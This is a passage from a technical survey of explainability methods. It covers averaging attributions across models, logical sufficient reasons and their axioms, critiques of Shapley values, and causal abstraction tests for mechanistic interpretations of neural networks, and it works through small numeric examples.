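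Laberge and colleagues therefore keep only the statements on which every sufficiently accurate model agrees. In this example, all five networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, so the explanation includes those comparisons but does not rank x₁ against x₂. They prove that every comparison they keep also holds in rankings based on averages, so their method is more cautious. But someone has to decide how accurate a model must be to count. A looser standard admits more models and leaves fewer shared comparisons. If only one model meets the standard, the explanation is that model's full ranking.

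The two remedies can therefore differ even with unlimited computing power. Averaging over enough models would rank worst perimeter above worst area, because worst perimeter had a slightly higher average importance (0.940 compared with 0.901). Unanimity would leave the two unranked, because many of the models rank worst area higher. A medical researcher looking for patterns in the disease might reasonably prefer either answer to a ranking from one model, which could change after retraining.

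A rejected loan applicant is in a different position, because one particular model rejected her. An explanation averaged over 25 models might give her a reason that played little part in that decision. Faithfulness therefore matters more to her than stability, although the lender could warn her that another training run might have produced a different main reason.

The lender could also avoid this choice by basing its decisions on the average of the 25 models' predictions. Laberge and colleagues note that when an attribution method is linear, averaging the models' attributions gives the same result as explaining the average model. The applicant's averaged explanation would then be faithful to the model that rejected her, and it would change less when the lender retrained. But the lender would have to train and run 25 models instead of one.

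## Logical reasons as a rival standard

Averaging over several models can make attributions more stable, but an attribution only divides a number among features. Researchers trained in formal logic instead look for a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision.

### Sufficient reasons and relevance

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, use an example from earlier work in which a college admits anyone who passes its entrance exam and also has a previous application, work experience or good grades. One applicant passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but has poor grades. The exam and the previous application guarantee her admission, whatever her other features are. The exam and the work experience also guarantee it.

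Each of these pairs is a sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, where removing any one of those features would lose the guarantee. It need not be the smallest such set.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction while the others stay the same. This applicant has two, one of which contains only the exam. The other contains both the earlier application and the work experience, because she would still get in if only one of them changed.

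Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive explanation would alter the prediction while leaving the sufficient reason unchanged, so the sufficient reason wouldn't guarantee the prediction. It also follows that the two kinds of explanation use the same features overall. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one explanation of either kind. Grades are irrelevant to this applicant's admission, although they matter for other applicants.

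These definitions depend only on which inputs count as possible and which outputs count as the same prediction, so they need no baseline and no average over a population.

### Axioms for reasons

Amgoud and Ben-Naim propose ten axioms for methods that explain a whole class, such as "admitted", rather than the prediction for one person. Such a method returns a set of reasons, each made up of feature values. A value is relevant to a class if changing it can take some member out of the class, and core if every member has it. For example, if everyone admitted must pass the exam but only some of them need good grades, passing the exam is core to admission and good grades are only relevant.

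The table shows which axioms each of three methods satisfies for every classifier. The first method returns all minimal sufficient reasons, and the second returns each core value as a separate reason. The third looks for minimal sufficient reasons but checks them only against a sample of inputs.

| Axiom | Requirement | Sufficient | Core | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | There is at least one reason | Yes | No | Yes |
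| Explainability | No reason is empty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irreducibility | No reason contains a superfluous value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feasibility | Every reason fits some member of the class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representativity | Every member of the class fits some reason | Yes | No | No |
| Relevance | Reasons contain only relevant values | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coreness | Reasons contain only core values | No | Yes | No |
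| Exhaustivity | Every relevant value appears in a reason | Yes | No | No |
| Core coverage | Every core value appears in a reason | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coherence | No input fits reasons for two classes | Yes | No | No |

The paper's own name for core coverage is "completeness", another unrelated use of that word.

Coreness conflicts with exhaustivity. Good grades are relevant to admission but not core, so exhaustivity requires a reason that mentions them, but coreness rules it out. Coreness also conflicts with the combination of success and explainability. The college rejects everyone who fails the exam, as well as first-time applicants who pass but have poor grades and no work experience. The rejected applicants don't all share any feature value, so only an empty reason for rejection could satisfy coreness.

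If a method satisfies feasibility, representativity and coherence, every reason it gives must guarantee its class. Suppose such a method gives a reason for admission that some rejected applicant also fits. By representativity, that applicant must also fit a reason for rejection. She then fits reasons for both classes, which violates coherence.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim also state that adding irreducibility leaves only one method, the one that returns all minimal sufficient reasons. This is slightly too strong. Suppose a lender consults credit bureau A for some applicants and bureau B for others, and approves anyone with a good report from the bureau it consults. Approval has three minimal sufficient reasons:

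- The lender consults A, and A's report is good.
- The lender consults B, and B's report is good.
- Both reports are good.

Everyone the lender approves fits one of the first two, so a method that leaves out the third still satisfies all four axioms, and every other axiom in the table except coreness. But an applicant with two good reports would not learn from it that the choice of bureau made no difference. Uniqueness would require a further axiom, such as one requiring a method to return every minimal sufficient reason.

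The sample-based method is Amgoud and Ben-Naim's abstract version of LIME and of Anchors, a program that explains predictions with if-then rules. Suppose the sample contains one admitted repeat applicant with work experience and one rejected first-time applicant without it. The method can then give work experience as a reason for admission and applying for the first time as a reason for rejection, even though a first-time applicant with work experience fits both.

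*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) again shows that some desirable properties of sample-based methods are incompatible. It identifies the whole family of methods that satisfy two key properties compatible with all the rest. These methods return sets of features that are sufficient but not always minimal. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) matches five sets of axioms to five families of methods that explain how a decision could have been different.

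### The collision with Shapley values

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) set out to check how well the SHAP software approximates exact Shapley values. They found that the two almost never ranked features in the same order. They then compared the exact values with sufficient reasons and found a more basic conflict. Irrelevant features could have nonzero Shapley values, and relevant features could have values of zero.

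The first kind of case can arise with only two features. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has enough income (x₁ = 1) or no other debts (x₂ = 0), so that f = x₁ OR NOT x₂. An applicant has enough income but also has other debts, so her input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. Her income guarantees approval, so her debts are irrelevant.

To compute the Shapley values, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their values and all combinations of the others are equally likely. Then v(∅) = 3/4, v(x₁) = 1, v(x₂) = 1/2 and v(x₁x₂) = 1. Income adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3/8. Debts add −1/4 if they come first and 0 if they come second, so their Shapley value is −1/8.

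The lender with two credit bureaus illustrates the opposite case. Its model has the same form as a function that Huang and Marques-Silva published in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023):

f = (x₁ AND NOT x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃)

Here x₁ and x₂ equal 1 if the reports from A and B are good, and x₃ equals 1 if the lender consults B. At (1, 1, 1), the choice of bureau, x₃, is relevant because x₂ and x₃ form a sufficient reason. But the Shapley values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1/8, 3/8 and 0. Adding x₃ after x₁ lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2, adding it after x₂ raises the average from 3/4 to 1, and adding it first or last changes nothing.

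An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. Another of their functions works like an alarm that rings if it is switched on and exactly one of three sensors reads 0. When the alarm is switched on and all three sensors read 1, it is silent. The sensor readings alone guarantee this, so the switch is irrelevant, yet it gets a score of +0.17 while each sensor gets −0.12.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features at each of their 16 inputs to see how common such cases are.

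| Case | Functions with at least one such case | Cases per 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0 |
| The same, and their scores have the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1 |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2 |

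The rankings use the absolute values of the scores. The percentages of functions are higher than the rates per prediction because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs is bad. The survey also gives every possible function equal weight, although most look nothing like a model that someone would train.

*A Refutation* proves that such functions exist for arbitrarily many features, but not that they are typical. Its lower bound on the number of functions that give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score is roughly the square root of the total number of functions. With four features, the bound is 249, far below the 65,320 that the survey found.

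### Guarantees and averages

A defender of Shapley values can reply that −1/8 is the right score for the applicant's debts. Among applicants whose income the lender doesn't know, learning that someone has other debts lowers the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2. The score is the average of this effect, −1/4, and the effect of debts once her income is known, which is zero. The dummy axiom doesn't require a score of zero, because debts change the output for people without enough income.

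The reply is persuasive because the two standards measure different things. Relevance concerns what it takes to guarantee this prediction, and the Shapley value measures how each fact changes the average prediction, so only the Shapley value depends on how common each kind of applicant is. If income and debts are independent, and a share p of applicants have enough income and a share q have other debts, the score for debts is −(1 − p)(1 − q)/2. Raising p from 50% to 90% while q stays at 50% changes the score from −0.125 to −0.025, even though the debts are irrelevant to this applicant's approval in both populations.

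Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate a narrower version of the reply, that an irrelevant feature can have a large score because it pushes the output the other way. They reject it because such a feature plays no part in setting or changing the prediction. Their survey shows that signs can't explain every case, since an irrelevant feature sometimes outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign. But the broader reply doesn't rely on signs. A fact can make an outcome more likely on average and still be unnecessary when another fact already guarantees it.

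Huang and Marques-Silva make a stronger case when they criticise how people describe Shapley values. They quote a claim from an early paper on using Shapley values to explain predictions, that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" will get a score of zero. Someone applying this claim to a particular approval could reasonably expect the applicant's debts to score zero. Similarly, someone who ranks the alarm's features by absolute score would conclude that its silence was mainly due to the switch, even though the alarm was on.

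### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep Shapley's formula and replace the value function. Their v(S) is 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature then gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise attributes the earlier problems solely to the choice of value function.

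| Explained input | Scores from average outputs | Scores from guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debts, (1, 1) | 3/8, −1/8 | 1, 0 |
| Two credit bureaus, (1, 1, 1) | 1/8, 3/8, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

The new scores are a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. They sum to 1 and are never negative, so they can't show that the applicant's debts counted against her. They also work for classes with no numerical order, such as types of disease, for which an average output has no meaning.

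The new scores satisfy all four Shapley axioms for the new game, but not completeness or linearity for the model. Some such loss is unavoidable. If the scores must sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, no linear method can give every irrelevant feature zero. The model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with all four inputs equally likely, is enough to prove this:

1. Write x₁x₂ as x₁ − x₁(1 − x₂). In the model x₁, only the first feature is relevant, so it gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.
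2. The model x₁(1 − x₂) returns 0 at (1, 1), and x₂ = 1 guarantees this. The first feature is therefore irrelevant, and the second gets 0 − 1/4 = −1/4.
3. By linearity, the scores for x₁x₂ are 1/2 and 1/4.
4. Writing x₁x₂ as x₂ − x₂(1 − x₁) instead gives 1/4 and 1/2, which contradicts step 3.

For a model that returns numbers, someone must also decide how close two outputs have to be to count as the same prediction. In a regression example from Létoffé and colleagues, the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it is 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), the scores based on averages are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂, although x₁ alone guarantees the output. If only equal outputs count as the same, the new scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If outputs that differ by up to 0.5 count as the same, x₂ alone is also sufficient and each feature gets 1/2. The paper sets the threshold at exactly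 0.5 but treats 3/2 and 1 as different, which contradicts its own definition.

Létoffé and colleagues also tried a less drastic value function, the share of inputs that keep the prediction the same. On six small decision trees, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and a version using this value function never did. But when a yes/no model returns 1, this share equals the average output, so the applicant's debts would still get −1/8.

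### The cost of certainty

Proving that a set of features guarantees a prediction means ruling out every exception, and checking inputs one by one soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Efficient algorithms can find one sufficient reason for several families of classifiers, but none are known for complex models in general. The new scores are even harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for a family of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to calculate, so no efficient algorithm exists for that family unless P = NP.

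*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a program called nuSHAP that estimates the new scores. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a sample or the training data, which makes it practical. On images of handwritten digits, it took 49 seconds on average, compared with 281 for SHAP. However, a set of features that guarantees the prediction within a sample may not do so for other inputs. If nobody else in the sample has an applicant's exact income, her income alone counts as sufficient, even if the model ignores it.

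The rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP often differed widely. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top features, their average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small iris dataset to 0.00 on the digits dataset. This confirms that the choice of value function matters in practice, but not that nuSHAP's rankings are more useful.

Logical explanations can also be too long or too numerous to help anyone. If a lender approves applicants who meet at least six of eleven conditions, an applicant who meets all eleven has 462 sufficient reasons, each with six conditions. A list of the relevant features is no more informative, since it contains all eleven. The new scores give each feature 1/11. Somebody has to choose which reason to show the applicant, and the definition of a sufficient reason provides no basis for choosing.

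The guarantee also depends on which inputs count as possible. Amgoud and Ben-Naim assume that every combination of feature values is possible. Suppose a model approves applicants only if two features both equal 1, and the two features are always equal in practice. If every combination counts, the only sufficient reason for an approval contains both features, because the model would reject an applicant for whom they differed. If only real applicants count, either feature is sufficient alone. Supporters of interventional and conditional Shapley values have the same dispute over impossible inputs.

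A single exception breaks a guarantee, so a set of features that fixes the prediction for 999,999 of a million possible inputs gets a value of 0, the same as the empty set. An analyst could instead accept sets that preserve the prediction 99% of the time, but would then have to choose the threshold and decide how likely each input is.

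## Causal abstraction and axioms for internal mechanisms

Sufficient reasons, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function that a model computes, so they can't show how a particular network computes it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm that a network runs. They can measure every number inside the network, so the hard part is deciding when a short description of those numbers is correct. Under causal abstraction, a description is correct if it predicts what happens when researchers change the numbers.

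### Two routes to the same state

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from the values of others. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and leaves the rules for the rest unchanged. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons, and an algorithm is one whose variables are the quantities it computes along the way.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates abstraction with an election. A detailed model contains 99 voters, two advertisements that a campaign can run, and the number of votes for a proposal. The voters form three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. A simpler model keeps only the advertisements, each group's total and whether the proposal wins. One can predict the effect of an advertisement by running it in the detailed model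 and then adding up the votes, or by running it in the simpler model. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both methods always give the same prediction.

In symbols, let L be the detailed model and H the simpler one. Let τ translate states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. Then for every allowed intervention i,

τ(Lᵢ) = H_ω(i)

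where Lᵢ is the state of L after the intervention i, and H_ω(i) is the state of H after the translated intervention. The example allows only interventions on the advertisements, because changing one person's vote has no clear counterpart in a model that contains only group totals.

Under an earlier definition, from Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, researchers could choose ω separately from τ and compared only the probabilities of outcomes. Beckers and Halpern show that very different models can then count as equivalent, so they propose a series of stricter definitions. In the strictest, called constructive abstraction, the researcher sorts the detailed variables into non-overlapping groups, and each group determines one variable of the simpler model. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies this definition to neural networks, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026)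 still treats it as the central one.

### Swapping one intermediate value

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, demonstrate the definition on a simple task. The input is four shapes, a, b, c and d, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, which one can write as (a = b) = (c = d). The obvious algorithm has three steps:

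1. Compute Y₁, which is True if a = b.
2. Compute Y₂, which is True if c = d.
3. Answer True if Y₁ and Y₂ are equal.

The team built a network by hand to run this algorithm. A simplified version codes the shapes as 1, 2 and 3 and has four hidden neurons in its first layer:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(c − d), h₄ = ReLU(d − c)

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, so p is zero when a = b and q is zero when c = d. The later layers compute |p − q| − 0.9(p + q) and output False if the result is positive, which happens only when exactly one pair matches.

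An interchange intervention tests whether h₁ and h₂ together have the same causal role as Y₁. It runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copies h₁ and h₂ from the source into the base's hidden state. It also copies Y₁ from source to base in the algorithm. If the roles match, the network and the algorithm should then give the same answer.

| Run | Shapes | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Y₁ | Y₂ | Algorithm | Network |
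|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | triangle, triangle, triangle, square | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | True | False | False | False |
| Source | square, triangle, triangle, triangle | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | False | True | False | False |
| Base after the swap | – | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | False | False | True | True |

The answer is False for both inputs, but the algorithm predicts that mixing them will produce True, and it does.

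The result depends on which neurons the researcher matches with Y₁. Suppose she matches it with h₁ alone and uses the source input (triangle, square, triangle, triangle). h₁ is 0 for both this source and the base, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs False. The algorithm predicts True, so this alignment fails.

The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of a base and a source. Swapping in Y₁ and Y₂ from two separate sources gives 531,441 combinations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked by computer that their hand-built network passes every test.

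### Scoring partial matches

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the base and the source are the same input.

This test can reject a description that only correlates with what the network does. Suppose the network has a fifth neuron, h₅, that equals 1 when a = b, but no later neuron takes it as input. A probe (a small model trained to predict a concept from a hidden state) could recover Y₁ perfectly from h₅. Yet swapping h₅ never changes the output, so the network agrees with the algorithm only when Y₁ is the same in the base and the source. If the shapes are random, each pair matches a third of the time, so the accuracy is (1/3)² + (2/3)², or about 56%. To recognize the mistake from this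 score, a researcher has to know that a neuron with no effect scores 56% on this task.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that any partial score also depends on the researcher's choices of how to measure the difference between two states, how often to test each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number. For example, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest error over all interventions, so a single bad swap can make a description look poor.

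### Learning where to look

Matching each variable with its own group of neurons can fail because networks often spread a concept over many neurons that also carry other concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers True if both are 1:

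h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, True if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The candidate algorithm stores x₁ and x₂ separately and then combines them. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the first stored value from the source to the base should give (1, 1) and the answer True. But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False.

The network does store x₁ and x₂ separately, but along directions tilted 20° from its neurons. Rotating the hidden state back gives y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂, which equal x₁ and x₂. If the researcher swaps y₁ instead of h₁ and undoes the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers True, as predicted. Every swap succeeds with this rotation.

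Even without the rotation, only one of the 16 possible swaps of h₁ gives an output that the algorithm doesn't predict, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 94%. A neuron with no effect would score 75%. A high score below 100% may therefore mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong, or that it is right but the researcher matched it to slightly the wrong part of the network.

Distributed alignment search looks for the right rotation automatically. The rotation is an alignment map, a function that re-expresses the hidden state so that parts of it can match the algorithm's variables. The search works as follows:

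1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many dimensions of the rotated state to match with each variable.
2. The program runs the network on a base and a source and rotates both hidden states.
3. It copies the chosen dimensions from source to base, undoes the rotation and runs the rest of the network.
4. It compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The network itself stays the same.

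Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on the task (a = b) = (c = d) and found a rotation with 100% accuracy. They also reached 100% on a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. Their algorithm for that task had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, as "dog" implies "mammal".

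The team then found that the part of the language model they had matched with this variable represented the two words separately, not the relation between them. A perfect score is possible in either case, because swapping both words also swaps the relation. In the shapes task, a layer that only copied a and b would also pass every test for Y₁. So the team checked whether the matched part splits into representations of the individual inputs. In the shapes network it doesn't, which is much better evidence than a perfect score that the network computes the two equalities at that point.

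### One language for several methods

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use causal abstraction to describe many existing methods in the same terms. Each method in effect tests a particular simple causal model of the network.

| Method | What the researcher does | Causal model tested |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fits a simple formula to the outputs for similar inputs | The input determines the output |
| Causal mediation | Measures how much of an input's effect passes through certain neurons | The input affects the neurons, which affect the output |
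| Ablation | Overwrites a component with zeros, an average or noise | The input and an on/off switch determine the output |
| Activation patching | Copies part of the hidden state from another input | An algorithm with intermediate variables |

LIME compares only outputs, so the structure of its formula, however elaborate, is no evidence of how the network works internally. Ablation can show that a network uses a component, but not what the network uses it for.

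Integrated Gradients can compute the effect of an interchange intervention. If a researcher applies it to a layer of hidden neurons and uses the source's values as the baseline, completeness makes the attributions sum to the change in output that the swap would cause. Running the swap directly takes far less compute, though.

Lundberg and Lee also expressed several methods in one form, but they then used a uniqueness theorem to argue for one of them. Causal abstraction has no such theorem. It defines when an algorithm correctly describes a network, but researchers must propose the algorithm and the alignment themselves.

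### Four axioms from program analysis

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for judging descriptions of a model's internal mechanisms by ad hoc standards, and propose a list of axioms instead. They borrow the idea from abstract interpretation, a way of analysing a computer program by running it on simplified values, such as "positive" or "negative", instead of exact numbers.

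Their axioms treat a network f and its interpretation as two programs with the same number of steps. For each step i, a function αᵢ translates the network's hidden state into the interpretation's symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into a hidden state. Let Tᵢ(x) be the network's state after i steps on input x, Hᵢ(x) the interpretation's state after i steps, hᵢ the interpretation's ith step alone, and Rᵢ the part of the network after step i.

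| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x) | The interpretation, run from the start, keeps pace with the network |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) | Each step is right when it starts from the network's actual state |
| Prefix replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x))) = f(x) | Replacing all the steps up to i leaves the output the same |
| Component replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) = f(x) | Replacing step i alone leaves the output the same |

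Each condition must hold for a random input with probability at least 1 − ε. To estimate ε, the team counts the test inputs that violate the condition and reports the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For example, with 80,000 test inputs and no violations, ε is 0.0000374.

The axioms about prefixes are necessary because small errors can accumulate. If each of 100 steps is wrong for 1% of inputs, the component axioms hold with ε = 0.01, but each step could be wrong for a different 1%, leaving the whole interpretation wrong for every input. Even if the errors were independent, up to 63% of inputs could go wrong at some step.

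### A network that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of two-part clauses. For example, the formula (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) is satisfiable because it holds when x₀ is true and the others are false. After training on 1.2 million formulas, each with ten clauses and up to five variables, the two-layer network classified 99.76% of new formulas correctly.

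The team concluded that the network tries out the possible assignments, of which five variables allow only 32. Their interpretation has three steps:

1. The first layer parses the text into a list of ten clauses.
2. In the second layer, 34 neurons check the clauses against particular assignments.
3. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

They described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simple description lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The detailed description uses small decision trees, which can also show that an assignment suppresses a neuron. The table gives ε as a percentage for the detailed description, with the value for the simple description in brackets where it differs.

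| Axiom | Parsing | 34 neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 (30.9) | 1.3 (0.3) |
| Component equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 (30.9) | 0.4 |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2 | 1.3 (0.3) | 1.3 (0.3) |
| Component replaceability | 4.2 | 1.3 (0.3) | 0.4 |

The simple description is much worse at predicting which neurons are active but slightly better at preserving the final answer, so a researcher who tested only outputs would prefer it. The 18.2% error is less severe than it looks, because a single wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a mismatch. If the neurons' errors were independent, each neuron would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time.

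To test whether the prefix axioms matter in practice, the team corrupted the interpretation by replacing 1% of the parsed clauses with random ones. About 10% of formulas then contained a wrong clause. The results for the component axioms changed only in the parsing step. Under prefix equivalence, the later steps also got worse, with ε rising from 18.2% to 21.2% for the neurons and from 1.3% to 3.2% for the output. The output was less affected than the parsing because many wrong clauses don't change whether a formula is satisfiable.

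### Deciding what counts as a match

These numbers depend on choices that the axioms leave open. The parsing result treats "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If they count as different clauses, ε for that step rises from 0.004% to 85%. Ignoring the order is reasonable because it doesn't affect whether a formula is satisfiable.

The choice of γ for the 34 neurons is harder to defend. α counts any activation above 0.5 as active, but γ sets active neurons to 2. If γ sets them to 0.5 instead, the share of formulas for which the interpretation changes the final answer rises from 1.3% to 25% under the detailed description. The real network may need several moderately active neurons to produce an answer of "satisfiable", whereas in the interpretation any one of them is enough. The larger value makes up for this simplification.

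Palumbo and colleagues also checked Neel Nanda and colleagues' interpretation of a network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. In this interpretation, the network turns the numbers into angles, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and picks the answer that fits best. For the middle step, Palumbo and colleagues first counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that came later, and found no mismatches. When they compared the numbers rounded to one decimal place, ε was 100%. The interpretation therefore captures the middle step's effects but not its exact values. They acknowledge that the looser comparison, by effects, makes the equivalence axioms less able to check what happens inside the network.

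### Moving to language models

The 2-SAT and addition networks are tiny, and each does a single task whose possible solutions researchers understand well. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adapts distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model. In the original search, researchers must choose how many dimensions each variable occupies, which means trying many sizes when the hidden state is large. The adapted version learns the boundaries between variables together with the rotation, so researchers don't have to try more sizes as the hidden state grows.

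Palumbo and colleagues sketch how their axioms could apply to a circuit that other researchers found in the language model GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Some of its components detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. They didn't run the full test, because the published account doesn't specify how the model combines several components that do the same job, or whether the suppressing signal represents the name itself or its position. The axioms are still useful without the test, because trying to apply them shows which claims are too vague to test.

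A language model may also store the same information in several places. Replacing one copy then has little effect on the output, so a wrong description of that copy can pass a test that replaces only that copy. Detecting the error requires intervening on several components at once. Palumbo and colleagues have only a preliminary axiom for this, and nobody can yet check it efficiently.

### A relation and a checklist

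Causal abstraction defines a relation between two causal models, while Palumbo and colleagues list conditions that a proposed interpretation must meet. They regard the two approaches as complementary, but criticise how researchers apply causal abstraction. The full definition of causal abstraction covers intermediate variables as well as outputs, but interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs.

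They give the example of a network that calculates 1/x from a positive input x and uses the result later. Suppose we interpret the network as storing x and inverting it later. Each number determines the other, so every swap has the predicted effect and this wrong interpretation gets a perfect score. The equivalence axioms can rule it out if α has to be linear, because no linear function maps 1/x to x for three or more values of x. If α can be any function, it can convert 1/x to x, and the interpretation satisfies the axioms.

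The axioms also miss some errors that swapping catches. Suppose the shapes network had, besides its unused neuron h₅, a similar neuron h₆ for c = d. An interpretation could use α to read the two equalities from h₅ and h₆, and γ to write them into h₁ to h₄, which the later layers do use. It would satisfy all four axioms without error, even though it reads the equalities from neurons that have no effect on the network's behaviour. Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

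Both approaches therefore depend on which translations between network and interpretation a researcher may use. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues don't want to restrict them to rotations, because a network may store some concepts nonlinearly. But causal abstraction becomes trivial when the alignment map can be any function, so some restriction is necessary. Neither the definition nor the four axioms determine what that restriction should be.

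## When many algorithms fit the same network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the alignment map is unrestricted and five assumptions hold, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The theorem assumes the following:

1. One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
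2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state from which the network clearly prefers it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption matters most because it means the hidden state still identifies the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

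To see how the proof works, suppose a network reads two bits and outputs whether they are the same. The algorithm under test stores the first bit and then compares it with the second.

1. Number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4. Each has its own hidden state, so the map can relabel the state for input n as the pair (n, n).
2. Match the first number in the pair with the algorithm's stored bit. Anyone who knows n knows that bit.
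3. Take 01 as the base and 11 as the source. Copying the first number from source to base turns (2, 2) into (4, 2). No input produces this pair, so the map can send it back to any unused hidden state.
4. The algorithm now has a first bit of 1 from the source and a second bit of 1 from the base, so it predicts "same". By the third assumption, some hidden state makes the network output "same", and the map sends (4, 2) there.

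The same method works for the other 11 mixed pairs. A network's output changes continuously, so any hidden state that clearly gives "same" has infinitely many nearby states that do too. The map therefore always has an unused state available, and every swap has the predicted effect. An algorithm that stored the second bit instead, or whether both bits are 1, would pass the same way.

The map has to match the network's own answers only when the base and the source are the same input. With a thousand inputs, that is one swap in a thousand. A network that cannot do the task at all could therefore still score 99.9%, because the map can produce the right answers on all the other swaps.

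The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, and point out that the proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs.

### High scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested how much of this happens in practice. They compared three kinds of alignment map: one that matches variables with individual neurons, a rotation, and a reversible neural network, which can compute nonlinear functions and run backwards.

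The first task was to compute (a = b) = (c = d), with lists of four numbers in place of shapes. With the nonlinear map, the algorithm that computes both equalities scored close to 100% on every layer of a trained network. With rotations, it matched the first two layers much better than the third, so a researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the third layer no longer stores the equalities separately. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

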